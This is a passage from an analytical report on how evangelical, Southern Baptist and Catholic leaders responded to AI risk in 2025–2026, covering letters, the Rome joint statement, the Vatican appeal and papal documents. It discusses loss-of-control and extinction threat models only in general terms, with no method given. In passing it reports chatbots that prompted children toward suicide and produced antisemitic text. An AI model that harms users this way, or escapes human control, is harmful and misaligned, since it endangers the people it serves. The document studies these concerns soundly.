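Both authors had long-standing ties to Trump. Rodriguez spoke at his first inauguration, and Moore served on the evangelical executive board of his first campaign. The White House they addressed was not receptive. Perrigo describes the president's AI team as full of advisers who dismissed the idea that a smarter-than-human system might escape control, and David Sacks, who led on AI policy, had warned that regulation would endanger America's position against China.

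The flattery was clearly useful in that setting. Ministers who opened with a demand to stop would have sounded like the regulators Sacks was warning about. By accepting the race and asking Trump to win it well, they let him agree without retreating. Readers who know the Book of Esther would see that their closing tribute, that God had positioned him for "such a time as this", also implies a duty to act. In the story, Mordecai tells Queen Esther that she may have gained her royal position for just such a time, and urges her to go to the king and prevent the slaughter of her people.

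Tactics are probably only part of the explanation. Moore's complaint about decisions driven by "naked self-interest or profit" is common among religious conservatives, who can admire a businessman president and still distrust technology companies. He also ran less risk with Trump's voters than with Trump's advisers. Polling on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found that Trump voters favoured oversight of AI by large margins, and found no issue on which most of them preferred fast development with minimal regulation. Campaigners published that poll in 2026, so it can't show what Moore knew in May 2025, but it suggests that loyalty to Trump is quite compatible with worry about AI.

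FLI handled at least part of the launch. According to Perrigo, its representatives shared the letter with journalists, which he saw as a sign of growing ties between religious groups and AI safety organisations. FLI also collects the signatures. The letter's contents suggest, however, that FLI did not simply write it and recruit two ministers to sign. FLI called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so it is unlikely to have volunteered the line about not wanting the AI revolution to slow. The sentence about uncontrollable machines is much closer to its usual argument. The letter was most likely a compromise between people who agreed on one point, although neither side has published an account of the drafting.

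*Time* and Fox News then covered the letter differently. Perrigo's report for *Time* opened with the dangers of out-of-control AI, while Fox News opened with evangelical leaders praising Trump's leadership and then turned to their warning. Fox summarised the worries of Musk, Gates and Altman as lost jobs and human suffering, leaving out Altman's remark about the end of the world. Its article reported that the pastors opposed uncontrollable machines, but not that anyone connected such machines with extinction.

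### The joint statement in Rome

By October, Moore's position had moved from an advisory council to a prohibition, which others also supported. About forty religious leaders, scholars and technologists spent two days in Rome discussing AI at a summit sponsored by the American Security Foundation. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) gives the fullest account of the meeting. Christian Daily dated the signing of the joint statement to 23 October, but Deseret News photographed people signing it on Wednesday 22 October, and the photographs are the better evidence. If the signing was on 22 October, it fell on the same day that FLI launched its call for a prohibition.

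Tyler Deaton, who founded the summit's sponsor, the American Security Foundation, told the paper that AI was "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom". He worried about chatbots that had prompted children to kill themselves and about models that produced antisemitic text for reasons their designers could not explain. Superintelligence was not the foundation's main concern. Deaton added that atheists help to fund the foundation because they also want models that are neutral about faith. The summit's chief practical project was a tool for grading how accurately and respectfully AI models treat religion. Gerrit Gong, a Latter-day Saint apostle, introduced the tool, and four universities were to build it. Deaton hoped that believers would use the grades to put consumer pressure on AI companies.

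The signatories based their joint statement on five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. None of the five rules out superintelligence. A company could follow the first four while training a system that would outperform everyone.

The signatories also insisted that AI should remain "under human control", a phrase that covers two separate demands. In the passages that Christian Daily quotes, they complain of authoritative systems "subordinating human judgment and agency", which is passive loss of control. A bank manager who rejects a loan because the software advised it has lost control in this sense, but could take it back. In a separate passage, the signatories draw a "moral red line" against building superintelligence. They add that AI can serve humanity only "by remaining a tool". This addresses active loss of control, in which a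 system works around its owner instead of serving as a tool.

The joint statement takes a firm position on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. FLI's press release uses the same looser wording. This and the nearly identical conditions for lifting the ban make it likely that whoever drafted the passage knew FLI's material. But the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025) credits the American Security Foundation with organising both the statement and the event, and does not mention FLI.

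The signatories included Anderson and Snead, of the conservative research institute in Washington, as well as Kim, Moore, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and the Jewish educators David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman. Although the group included people who argue about law and ethics professionally, hardly any of them drew attention to the red line. The institute's announcement quotes the demand for human control, and Anderson's comment praises AI's potential "if responsibly developed and managed" but does not mention superintelligence. Deseret News lists the five principles but omits the red line. A catalogue at Calvin University gives the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025) eighteen subject tags, including dignity and large language models but not superintelligence.

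There are at least two ways to read this. Publicists may have judged, probably correctly, that their readers cared about children and chatbots and had never heard of superintelligence. Or most signatories may have signed for the five principles and accepted the red line as an addition that nobody wanted to oppose. People can sign a long statement because they like parts of it. FLI's statement is a single sentence, so signing it is better evidence that someone wants superintelligence stopped than signing the Rome document.

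### Two signatures in one week

Moore and Kim signed both. Their published comments on the prohibition don't mention Rome, so we can only infer the reasons from the circumstances. Deseret News lists both men among the evangelicals at the summit and reports that Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser, helped to open it. The three people FLI presented as faith leaders that week were Moore, Kim and Benanti. This overlap suggests that FLI found all three through one network of people already working on AI and religion, and it makes them look less like independent voices from separate traditions. No source shows that FLI timed its launch to the summit.

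The two texts also served different purposes. FLI's sentence was written for governments and the general public, and it contained no theology, so believers and atheists could sign it together. The Rome statement gave Christians and Jews their own theological reasons, and it also covered the everyday harms that pastors often hear about. Someone who accepted the red line in one document had no reason to refuse it in the other, so signing both was easy.

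The National Association of Evangelicals gave the joint statement the wrong name on its website. It announced that Kim and others had endorsed the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", but the five principles it listed are those of the 2025 joint statement, which Kim signed. The real Rome Call dates from 2020, and two of its six principles, inclusion and impartiality, have no counterpart among the headings of the five. The joint statement's signatories also cite the Rome Call as an earlier text.

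The error could mislead anyone trying to work out where evangelicals stand. Microsoft, IBM and dozens of universities and other technology companies have signed or supported the Rome Call, according to Religion News Service. The Rome Call places no limit on capability, so a company can support it while building the most capable AI it can. A reader who followed the association's label to the Vatican's text would conclude that Kim had joined a broad, undemanding consensus, and would not learn that he had agreed to a red line. The association's summary would not have corrected that impression, because it mentions independent evaluation, AI systems that cite their sources, protection for children and safeguards against AI replacing spiritual authorities, but leaves out superintelligence.

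### Kim and the National Association of Evangelicals in 2026

After October the two ministers worked with somewhat different groups. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders stayed close to FLI and endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Kim continued with the American Security Foundation's summits and attended the second, in Athens, in late May, just as Pope Leo published his encyclical on AI. According to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, participants reaffirmed the joint statement, which the association now called by its proper name. The announcement again presents the five principles as central to the statement.

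Kim described the same sequence that July in a Wall Street Journal article, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (Kim, 2026). Kim named the five principles and wrote that the Rome statement set out "the moral architecture of the AI age". The long extract that TaxProf Blog reprinted does not mention the red line, superintelligence or extinction. Its closest reference to loss of control is a general exhortation, "We must shape AI before it shapes us", which seems to be more about culture and habit than about machines that resist correction.

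Kim's theological argument is more developed than anything in his earlier comment for FLI. He says that in the ancient Near East the image of God was a royal title that kings used to justify their power. Genesis gives that title, and the dignity that comes with it, to everyone, "slave and sovereign" alike. From this he argues for protecting children, truth and human worth against a market that will not protect them on its own. The argument works well against companies that treat people as data and against a small group that might use AI to rule everyone else, but it does not settle whether a government should prohibit superintelligence. A supporter of the ban could say that no one may gamble with the lives of six or eight billion image-bearers, but this assumes that superintelligence really does put those lives at risk, and Kim does not make that case in the extract.

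Kim's view of regulation is harder to reconcile with the call he had signed for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. He writes that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake" and need not stifle innovation, but even a narrow prohibition is a brake. Perhaps he was thinking only of rules for ordinary AI and would still support prohibiting superintelligence. That would be consistent with his comment for FLI, in which he objected to a race without clear moral limits. He may also have changed his mind, or thought that readers of a business newspaper would respond better to a plea for guardrails. Nine months after signing, he had an unusually good opportunity to argue for a prohibition, but the reprinted passages contain no such argument.

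In 2025 his association, the National Association of Evangelicals, lobbied against a proposal in Congress to block state laws on AI for ten years. Its *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* argued that people, "not machines", bear God's image and that technology must serve that dignity. This was more combative than Moore's letter of the same spring, in which ministers asked the president to seek advice from ethicists. The association asked legislators to preserve the power to regulate, but it was defending that power over AI in general, not superintelligence in particular.

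In October 2026 the association issued a policy statement on AI. This could be the most important text of the series, because it represents the organisation's position, whereas Kim's signatures committed only him. Mint's *AI has a god problem*, a column first published in the Wall Street Journal, mentions the statement in one sentence and doesn't describe its contents. The column therefore doesn't show whether the association has adopted or dropped the red line, or what position it takes on loss of control and extinction. It shows only that by that autumn the association considered AI important enough for a formal position.

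### The Southern Baptists and AI in ministry

Southern Baptists were the first large group of American evangelicals to publish on AI, in 2019 and again in 2023. Their main text of 2026 took a different direction from Moore and Kim. *Lifeway, SBC Leaders Respond to Research Findings with AI in Christian Ministry* (Waggoner, 2026) presents it as guidance to help pastors and ministers apply AI. Lifeway Christian Resources, the publishing arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, led a group of the denomination's leaders in writing the text, which is named after Lifeway's home town of Brentwood, Tennessee.

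Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) advises ministers to pursue wisdom, champion the dignity that God gives to people, promote truth in an age of misinformation, be above reproach in their own use of AI and protect the privacy of their congregations. This advice would help a pastor decide whether to let a chatbot draft his sermon, or whether to paste a list of prayer requests into it. It gives him no direct help in deciding whether companies should be allowed to build a superintelligence, which is a question for governments and does not come up in running a church.

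The Brentwood paper and the Rome summit started from similar beliefs but reached different conclusions. The paper cites Genesis 1 for the belief that people bear God's image and are fundamentally distinct from machines. It also holds that technology "is not morally neutral", much as participants in the Rome summit rejected the view that AI is like every earlier invention. Yet the Rome signatories opposed superintelligence, while the Brentwood paper set out rules of conduct for clergy. Belief in the image of God evidently does not settle the question by itself. The Rome signatories added the belief that companies are racing to build something people may be unable to control.

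The same difference appears in how the word "tool" is used. In November 2026 the Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions issued its own reminder on AI. Yaffee (2026), in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*, summarised its message as "AI is a tool and does not supersede faith in God or the Bible". The Alabama Baptists take it for granted that AI is a tool, and worry that believers will forget this and give a machine the trust they owe to God. The Rome signatories say that AI has to *remain* a tool, which implies that it might not. The extinction argument depends on the possibility that it won't. Even if every church member obeyed a teaching never to worship a machine, a laboratory elsewhere could still lose control of one.

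## Vatican advisers and diplomats on superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

A group meeting at the Vatican appealed to Pope Leo XIV for almost the same prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for nearly six weeks later, in October 2025. The group included Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser who also signed FLI's call. A year later, when the heads of several AI companies asked for a slowdown, journalists asked for the Vatican's view, and a cardinal, Benanti and the pope all answered. The appeal is far more explicit about superintelligence than any of those answers, but it has far less authority.

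### Writing the appeal

The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body named after Pope Francis's encyclical on human fraternity, held a World Meeting on Human Fraternity in Rome on 12 and 13 September 2025. Riccardo Luna, an Italian journalist, coordinated a working group that wrote a text on AI for the meeting. LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), a newsletter by one of the members, describes how the group held several online meetings before about fifteen people went through the draft line by line at the Fabric of Saint Peter, the office that maintains the basilica. The discussions were "at times heated", and members debated both the placement of commas and the meaning of "superintelligence".

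Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, FLI's president, have all warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Hinton followed the work online, and the other three attended in person. Other members were better known for their work on the harm AI already does or on who gets to use technology. They included the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, Lorena Jaume-Palasí of The Ethical Tech Society and Nnenna Nwakanma, a Nigerian campaigner for open access to the internet. The group agreed on a text even though the two camps often compete for attention.

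Benanti was the group's best-known churchman. LeggeZero describes him as a professor and a "former AI advisor for Pope Francis", but FLI's press release a month later presented him as still holding that role. Later news reports have generally called him an adviser to the Vatican.

### The red lines

*Fraternity in the age of AI* sets out eleven principles. Several resemble those in earlier religious documents on AI: respect for human life and dignity, safety testing before and after release, fair sharing of the benefits, and care with energy, water and minerals. Others are prohibitions. AI systems should never make life-or-death decisions, whether in war, policing, border control, healthcare or the courts. No government should grant them legal personhood or rights, and nobody should use them for domination, social scoring or unwarranted mass surveillance. The document also opposes an "irresponsible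 race" between companies or countries towards ever more powerful AI.

The passage on superintelligence comes under the second principle, that AI must be "a tool, not an authority". The drafters call it morally unacceptable to build uncontrollable systems or to delegate too many decisions to machines, and they want the law to prohibit both. The two cases correspond to active and passive loss of control. The drafters conclude that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "clear and broad public consent".

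FLI's October statement uses the same eleven words about scientific consensus. The overlap is unsurprising, since Benanti, Hinton, Russell, Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari all took part in both projects. Either FLI borrowed the wording from the Vatican group or Tegmark introduced it there, and the published accounts don't establish which. The joint statement that Christian and Jewish leaders signed in Rome that October has similar conditions. All three statements appeared within six weeks, and they probably repeat one formula rather than show three religious or moral bodies reaching the same conclusion separately.

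The two texts differ on the second condition. FLI asks for "strong public buy-in", which could mean little more than general enthusiasm. The appeal asks for consent, which people give before an event and which suggests a vote or some other formal decision. The appeal is a little stricter, though it doesn't specify whose consent counts or how anyone would collect it.

The appeal and FLI differ more over how they define superintelligence. The appeal describes "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence", a much lower bar than FLI's. It does not specify which humans or which tasks, and the word "potential" could cover a system that has not yet surpassed any human. That might help a regulator who wanted to act early, before a company knew what its system could do, but it would also give every company a reason to argue that its product fell outside the definition.

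The appeal goes further on enforcement than FLI's one-sentence statement, calling for a binding international treaty and an independent institution with enforcement powers. LeggeZero compares this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspectors who could visit large AI laboratories. Critics of FLI's statement complained that it did not explain how a ban would work. The September group had already sketched an answer, though inspectors would still need to know what to look for.

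The appeal does not use the word "extinction". The nearest phrase is a demand that developers avoid "catastrophic effects on humans and society", but the examples that follow are deception, delusion, addiction and loss of autonomy. Four of the people most associated with the extinction argument helped write the appeal, but it leaves out their best-known worry. The most likely explanation is compromise. The appeal opens by stating that AI "is already causing significant harm", and it asks scientists to listen to data workers, the often badly paid people who label material for AI systems. Members who cared most about such harms could accept a limit on superintelligence as a matter of human control, without agreeing that it might kill everyone.

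One of the appeal's more unusual demands is a right "to live free of AI". LeggeZero suggests that hospitals, schools and public offices would have to offer an alternative without AI and could not penalise people for choosing it. The demand does not address extinction, because nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that had escaped control.

### An appeal to the pope

The drafters addressed their text to Leo, "to all Global Leaders" and "to all People of Good Will". They call themselves "an independent roundtable" of people from different nations, backgrounds and faiths, and LeggeZero stresses that secular scientists, entrepreneurs, activists and lawyers worked on it together. The appeal is therefore a request to the pope, not a statement by him. A Vatican foundation started the project and provided the room, much as a Vatican academy had proposed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, but the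 Vatican bodies' involvement did not make either text Church teaching.

The appeal was public by 12 September 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI at the Vatican*, Tegmark, Bengio, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the musician will.i.am and others signed it "to present to Pope Leo". LeggeZero likewise calls it a document for delivery to the pope. Neither reports that he received it or how he responded, so these sources confirm only a plan to present it.

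FLI's summary for its subscribers mentions the principle that AI should stay a tool and the one about human life and dignity. It leaves out the clause on superintelligence, although FLI was about to launch a campaign on that subject.

### Benanti's argument

Benanti made his own case in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an essay for Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Despite the title, he cites no pope, council or encyclical. Much of the essay restates the appeal, often in the same words. He repeats that AI systems must be "legal objects, never subjects", that technology must not make people "redundant" or "disenfranchised", and that humans have a right to live free of AI. His additions are mostly religious. He writes that human intelligence is sacred because wisdom, moral reasoning and a leaning towards truth and beauty are qualities of the soul, and that an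 algorithm "cannot possess the breath of life".

His argument about superintelligence starts from people's duty to direct their own future, which they would abandon if they handed their most important decisions to a machine or built one they could not control. He concludes that AI must remain a tool and never become "a master", and that the development of superintelligence cannot go ahead without "sufficient oversight", a verified scientific consensus on safety and control, and clear public consent.

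This gives Benanti a reason to object that many secular critics of superintelligence lack. Someone who fears only extinction would have no further complaint if engineers proved that the system would never hurt anyone. Benanti would still object, because he would see a superintelligence that ran hospitals, courts and governments kindly, and better than people do, as a master. For the same reason, his argument about control does not depend on whether a machine without a soul could be dangerous.

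The same reasoning is less useful for judging how urgent the problem is. If the main wrong is that people give up their agency, then a council that lets software decide who gets housing already commits a small version of it, and superintelligence would be the extreme case. Extinction would be different in kind, because nobody would be left to reverse the decision. Benanti does not mention extinction. He refers to people who fear "the eclipse of human agency", and the dangers he lists include autonomous weapons, surveillance, addiction and environmental damage. He probably signed FLI's call more because of these concerns about mastery and control than because he believes AI is likely to kill everyone.

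Benanti also argues that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Only humans have moral and legal agency, so developers, companies and governments must answer for what their systems do, and may not use the "black box" complexity of their inventions as an excuse. This is a strong point for ordinary harms, because if a hospital could blame its software for a death, nobody would have much reason to make the software safer. After human extinction, however, there would be no court to assign blame and no victims to compensate, so the principle can only work beforehand. A company that admits it cannot control what it is building is already responsible for taking that risk, whatever the outcome. Benanti does not say this explicitly, but it would support the prohibition he signed better than his remarks on liability do.

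Benanti argues in the essay that AI should not have rights, because rights should belong only to "those capable of duties and moral reflection". This step is weak even on Catholic terms, since newborn babies are capable of neither and the Catholic Church is very unlikely to deny that they have rights. He could repair the argument by basing rights on being human, a view he plainly holds already.

Benanti's proposed conditions are also slightly looser than those in the FLI statement he signed in October. The statement requires a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, whereas Benanti asks for a consensus that advanced AI *can* be built safely. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. His phrase "sufficient oversight" also sounds more like regulation than prohibition. He was writing an opinion piece, so this may just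 be loose phrasing.

### What officials said in September 2026

The Holy See, the Church's central government, had a position on international rules before any company asked for a slowdown. In June 2025, Fox Business' *Pope Leo takes on AI as a potential threat to humanity* reported that the Vatican was pushing for a binding treaty on AI, which some technology executives wanted to avoid. Leo, then a few weeks into his papacy, had told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had defended factory workers in an earlier industrial revolution, and the new pope said dignity, justice and labour were at stake in this one. In *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (August 2026), Leo XIV called AI and human dignity "one of the defining questions of our age".

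On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his proposal to pace AI development, and other company heads supported him. *For Pope Leo, the risk of an AI apocalypse* (2026), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, collected the Church's responses. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's top diplomat, said at an event in Rome that "the future of humanity is really at stake here". He warned countries against trying to "go it alone" and asked everyone to help establish "common rules that can genuinely govern this phenomenon".

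Parolin's first remark could describe extinction, but it could equally describe a future in which people survive but live badly. Churchmen often use such language about war, climate change or the family. He was clearer about the remedy, which was common rules, but in the remarks that Reuters quoted he did not say whether these should ban superintelligence, limit the speed of development or only require labels on AI-generated images.

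The US bishops' conference also avoided taking a side. On 16 September several of its leaders met AI executives, and the conference said it had created a task force on AI. In its statement, the conference referred to keeping "any system of artificial intelligence at the service of humanity" and to "real and present dangers". The first phrase could include superintelligence, but the second suggests that the bishops were thinking mainly about existing AI. When Reuters asked about the Vatican's own contacts with AI companies, Benanti replied that the Church is decentralised and that local bishops lead some of these discussions. The task force may therefore matter more for American companies than its modest announcement implies.

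Two Catholic specialists were more direct. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs the company behind a Catholic AI service, called the warnings "reasonable" and "overdue" in an OSV News report, *Experts* (Christian, 2026). Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University and a member of a Vatican working group on AI ethics, thought the people closest to the technology deserved particular respect on the subject. Neither man speaks for the Church. Green's argument would also apply to Yann LeCun, who is very close to the technology and thinks the danger of extinction is exaggerated.

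### An "AI apocalypse"

Reuters opened its report by claiming that the Vatican had warned of an AI apocalypse years before AI companies did, but the early warnings it cited were much narrower. In 2019 Pope Francis told a conference that misinformation spread by AI could start a world war, and the Rome Call of 2020 was about profit and jobs. A world war might well be apocalyptic, but people would be fighting it, whereas the extinction argument is about machines that escape human control.

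The same report also made Leo sound more alarmed than he was in his speech of 24 September. It stated that AI "has introduced" new dangers to security and peace, and that he urged global leaders to "govern wisely" in overseeing it. In the official text, *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026), Leo XIV told scientists that cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons "may" bring such dangers if people develop or use them without adequate safeguards and human oversight. The words "govern wisely" come from a general sentence about technological power, which also mentions a duty to care for those who bear the consequences. The other risks he listed were surveillance, manipulation, discrimination and the heavy use of energy and water. He also hoped that AI would help medicine and food production, then spent several paragraphs on climate change.

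The next day, Leo XIV spoke at UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, about what AI does to people's sense of their own worth. In *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026), he based the Holy See's work there on the dignity of every human being made in God's image. Veja's *Em Paris, Papa Leão XIV alerta para os riscos da inteligência artificial* reports his complaint that people now call computer systems intelligent while judging human life by its efficiency and discarding those who no longer produce. He worried that AI without shared ethical rules would multiply disinformation. Euronews' *Pope* (2026) took its headline from his warning that AI could become "an instrument of domination and injustice". All of these serious concerns about power and dignity could arise without superintelligence.

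Benanti came closest to the extinction argument in that week's coverage when he compared the Vatican's warnings about AI with the popes' long campaign for nuclear disarmament. Both technologies could threaten everybody, including countries that don't build them, and a government that holds back alone may fear its rivals. Somebody has to decide to use a nuclear weapon, though, while the worry about superintelligence is that it would act without anyone's decision. Disarmament also requires dismantling existing weapons, but nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so governments would only have to agree not to start. If anything, the analogy supports a prohibition more strongly than a slowdown, because the popes wanted countries to give up nuclear weapons, not build them more slowly. Benanti did not draw that conclusion for Reuters. He also likened AI-powered drones to landmines, which suggests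 that he still had weapons in mind.

President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that fears about AI's danger to humanity were a "hoax". On 28 September, a journalist on Pope Leo's flight home from France asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophic risks. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He called for dialogue, study and investigation so that AI never becomes able to "destroy humanity".

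This is plainly about the survival of the species, so the headline was fair here. Leo did not estimate the risk or explain how it might come about, and he relied on experts' judgment rather than his own. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) adds that he was not "in panic mode" and slept at night. He wanted political leaders, AI companies and social organisations to "come together and look at what is happening already". An answer to a journalist on an aeroplane has far less authority than an encyclical, but it is still good evidence of what the pope thinks, perhaps better than a prepared speech that officials helped write.

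Leo was also sceptical of the industry's promises. Nvidia, the chipmaker, had just announced a way to build guardrails into some AI models, and he pointed out that its chief executive wanted "no limits placed and no government regulation".

### The meeting of 30 October

A month later the Vatican invited some of the people who had drafted the 2025 appeal back to Rome, this time to meet its officials. The Pontifical Academy for Life and FLI organised the event. RIIAL's *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana*, which reprints a Vatican News report, lists Tegmark, Russell, Valérie Pisano of the Canadian AI institute Mila and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among the participants. They came to talk with the Vatican's commission on AI, which Leo had set up in May under Cardinal Michael Czerny. Czerny wanted to move from words and ideas to possible policies, and asked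 who should do what.

According to 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, a Bulgarian report that cites the Holy See's press office, Russell warned the meeting that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and themselves admit that success would very likely kill every person on Earth. His account of their views is stronger than the 2023 statement on extinction that several of those developers signed, but the officials who advise the pope on AI had now heard the argument directly from one of its main proponents.

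Leo received about twenty of the participants that morning and offered them five considerations. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the first in English: the future of AI is "not pre-determined", and people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject its applications". Leo criticised those who see AI merely as a race to win. *Mai delegare all'intelligenza artificiale la decisione di togliere una vita umana* (Valledaostaglocal, 2026) reports that he preferred a reliable system that serves people to an extremely powerful one whose consequences are hard to predict and control. He repeated that machines are tools, not persons, and opposed giving them legal personhood, as the 2025 appeal had done.

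The preference for reliability over power is close to FLI's case against superintelligence, but it is limited to "applications". A government can reject an application, such as an AI judge or an AI border guard, while a company goes on developing the underlying system. FLI wants to stop development itself. According to TVN24's *Papież apeluje o "rozbrojenie" sztucznej inteligencji*, the only ban Leo asked for was on lethal autonomous weapons. He asked for it in front of the president of the organisation behind the call to prohibit superintelligence, so he almost certainly knew of that larger demand.

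None of the officials quoted that autumn endorsed a pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence. The nearest exception is an Associated Press story, published by ABC News, reporting that Leo had used his encyclical to call for a slowdown. Even if that reading is correct, a slower race could still end in superintelligence, which is why some campaigners for a ban dislike the idea of a slowdown.

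The officials' caution has at least two plausible causes. Parolin has to deal with governments that disagree widely and are more likely to discuss common rules than a ban that Trump had already mocked. The Church also tends to leave technical questions to specialists. 24 Chasa reports that the Holy See's press office accompanied news of the October meeting with a line from the encyclical in which the Church declines to offer a final opinion on very specific questions and encourages honest debate among experts. Russell and LeCun give opposite answers to one such question, whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

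Leo told the October meeting that the "most urgent" challenge was finding international institutions to put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race* (2026). A prohibition would need such an institution as much as milder rules would, since somebody has to inspect the laboratories. The 2025 appeal had asked him for moral leadership towards both a treaty and a halt to superintelligence. By the end of October 2026, he had publicly taken up the request for international rules but not the one for a halt.

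## What Catholic teaching says about AI risk and what it leaves out

Apart from speeches and interviews, the Church's teaching on AI is mostly in two documents, a doctrinal note of January 2025 and Leo's encyclical of May 2026. The note includes a short passage on AI as a threat to human survival. The encyclical is longer and has more authority, but it has no such passage. Several writers on AI safety considered the omission a serious failure, while others thought Leo was right to concentrate on harm that people already suffer.

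### The doctrinal note of January 2025

Two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, wrote *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), and Pope Francis approved it. Most of its 117 paragraphs compare human intelligence with AI or offer guidance on subjects such as schools, hospitals, work and the news. The document also defines AGI as a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, and reports that some people expect it to become a "superintelligence". Others fear that such developments could "eclipse the human person", and some would welcome that. The document calls these possibilities hypothetical and doesn't estimate how likely they are.

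The officials discuss human survival in paragraph 101, in the part of the note about war, just after discussing weapons that find and strike targets without human intervention. They argue that it is a small step from machines that can kill precisely by themselves to machines capable of large-scale destruction. Some AI researchers therefore fear an "existential risk", which the officials explain as technology that might act in ways that threaten the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself". They write that this danger "demands serious attention".

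This is narrower than the danger most of those researchers have in mind. In paragraph 101 the disaster begins with weapons, while in the extinction argument it could begin with a system built for a peaceful purpose, such as running factories or curing diseases. A treaty against autonomous weapons would remove much of the danger the officials describe, but every company now trying to build superintelligence could obey it and continue that work.

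In the next paragraph, the Vatican officials treat this danger as less pressing than the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions. They call the risks of AI "theoretical" and argue that nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, whereas past atrocities are clear warnings of what people will do. This is a sensible way to rank dangers that recur, but nobody could have learned about human extinction from experience, so the lack of a precedent is no reason to think it unlikely.

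Paragraph 45, which isn't about weapons, is closer to what researchers mean by loss of control. The officials write that as AI models get better at learning independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". They ask how to make sure that AI systems work for the good of people "and not against them", which is nearly a statement of the alignment problem. But they also write in the same paragraph that AI systems ultimately pursue the goals humans have assigned them. If that were always true, the argument for extinction risk would fail at an early step, because it depends on a system ending up with a goal its makers did not intend. The officials don't reconcile the two statements, and go on to discuss who is responsible when people use AI to make decisions.

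Antiqua et Nova gives its most openly religious warning near the end, where it cautions against idolatry, the giving of trust or worship owed to God to something people have made. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible because those could not speak, while AI can at least appear to. People who turned to AI as something greater than themselves would be worshipping human work and would become its slaves. This could happen with an ordinary chatbot, and it is a separate danger from extinction, since an AI system could kill everyone without anyone having worshipped it.

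### What Leo teaches about AI

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* applies the Church's social teaching to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on factory labour, and the Vatican published it ten days later. It has 245 paragraphs and, according to First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, nearly 43,000 words. The first two of its five chapters cover earlier popes and general principles, so Leo doesn't discuss AI in detail until the third.

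Leo draws on two Bible stories throughout the letter. At Babel, people with a single language and a single technology try to build a tower to heaven, and end up scattered and unable to understand one another. In Jerusalem, after the exile, Nehemiah gives each family a section of the ruined wall to rebuild. Leo uses Babel to represent technology used for pride, profit and domination, and Jerusalem to represent shared work with God at its centre. He writes that the main choice is between these two ways of building, not between a "yes" and a "no" to technology.

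People who want to prohibit superintelligence are saying "no" to only one technology. Leo's framing does not rule this out, since he also asks everyone to "abandon the construction of yet another Tower of Babel". But Babel is a poor picture of extinction, because the builders lose their common language and nobody dies. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) described the modern tower as an achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. Nearly everyone dies in the Genesis flood, but Leo mentions Noah only to explain where the Babel story falls in the book.

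Leo begins his discussion of AI itself in paragraph 98, where he writes that current systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Developers don't design every detail but create a framework within which the intelligence "grows". He says that much of what happens inside these systems remains unknown to science, and that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. People who worry about losing control of AI often start from the same gap in knowledge, since engineers who don't know how a system works can't be sure what it will do. Leo's conclusion is milder: the world needs more research and more moral and spiritual discernment.

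In paragraph 99 he sounds much more certain. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate" certain functions of human intelligence and do not understand what they produce. He says they have no body, feel no joy or pain, and have no conscience. He accepts that they often surpass people in speed and computing capacity, but regards this power as "entirely tied to data processing".

In paragraphs 106 and 107, Leo defends prudence and "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI" as responsible care for the human family, because technology grows faster than the laws and institutions that should govern it. He also argues that "alignment", or giving machines human values, is not enough if a few people choose the values. AI companies would then impose their own moral vision on everyone, and that vision would become "the invisible infrastructure" of their systems. He wants open debate about those values,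 shared standards of justice, and politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating".

This is a real objection to what many AI companies do, and some safety researchers share it. But Leo's worry about who would choose an AI system's values assumes that the system would reliably follow them. Researchers who warn of extinction worry first that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system do that, so even a democratic choice of values would not help if the training failed.

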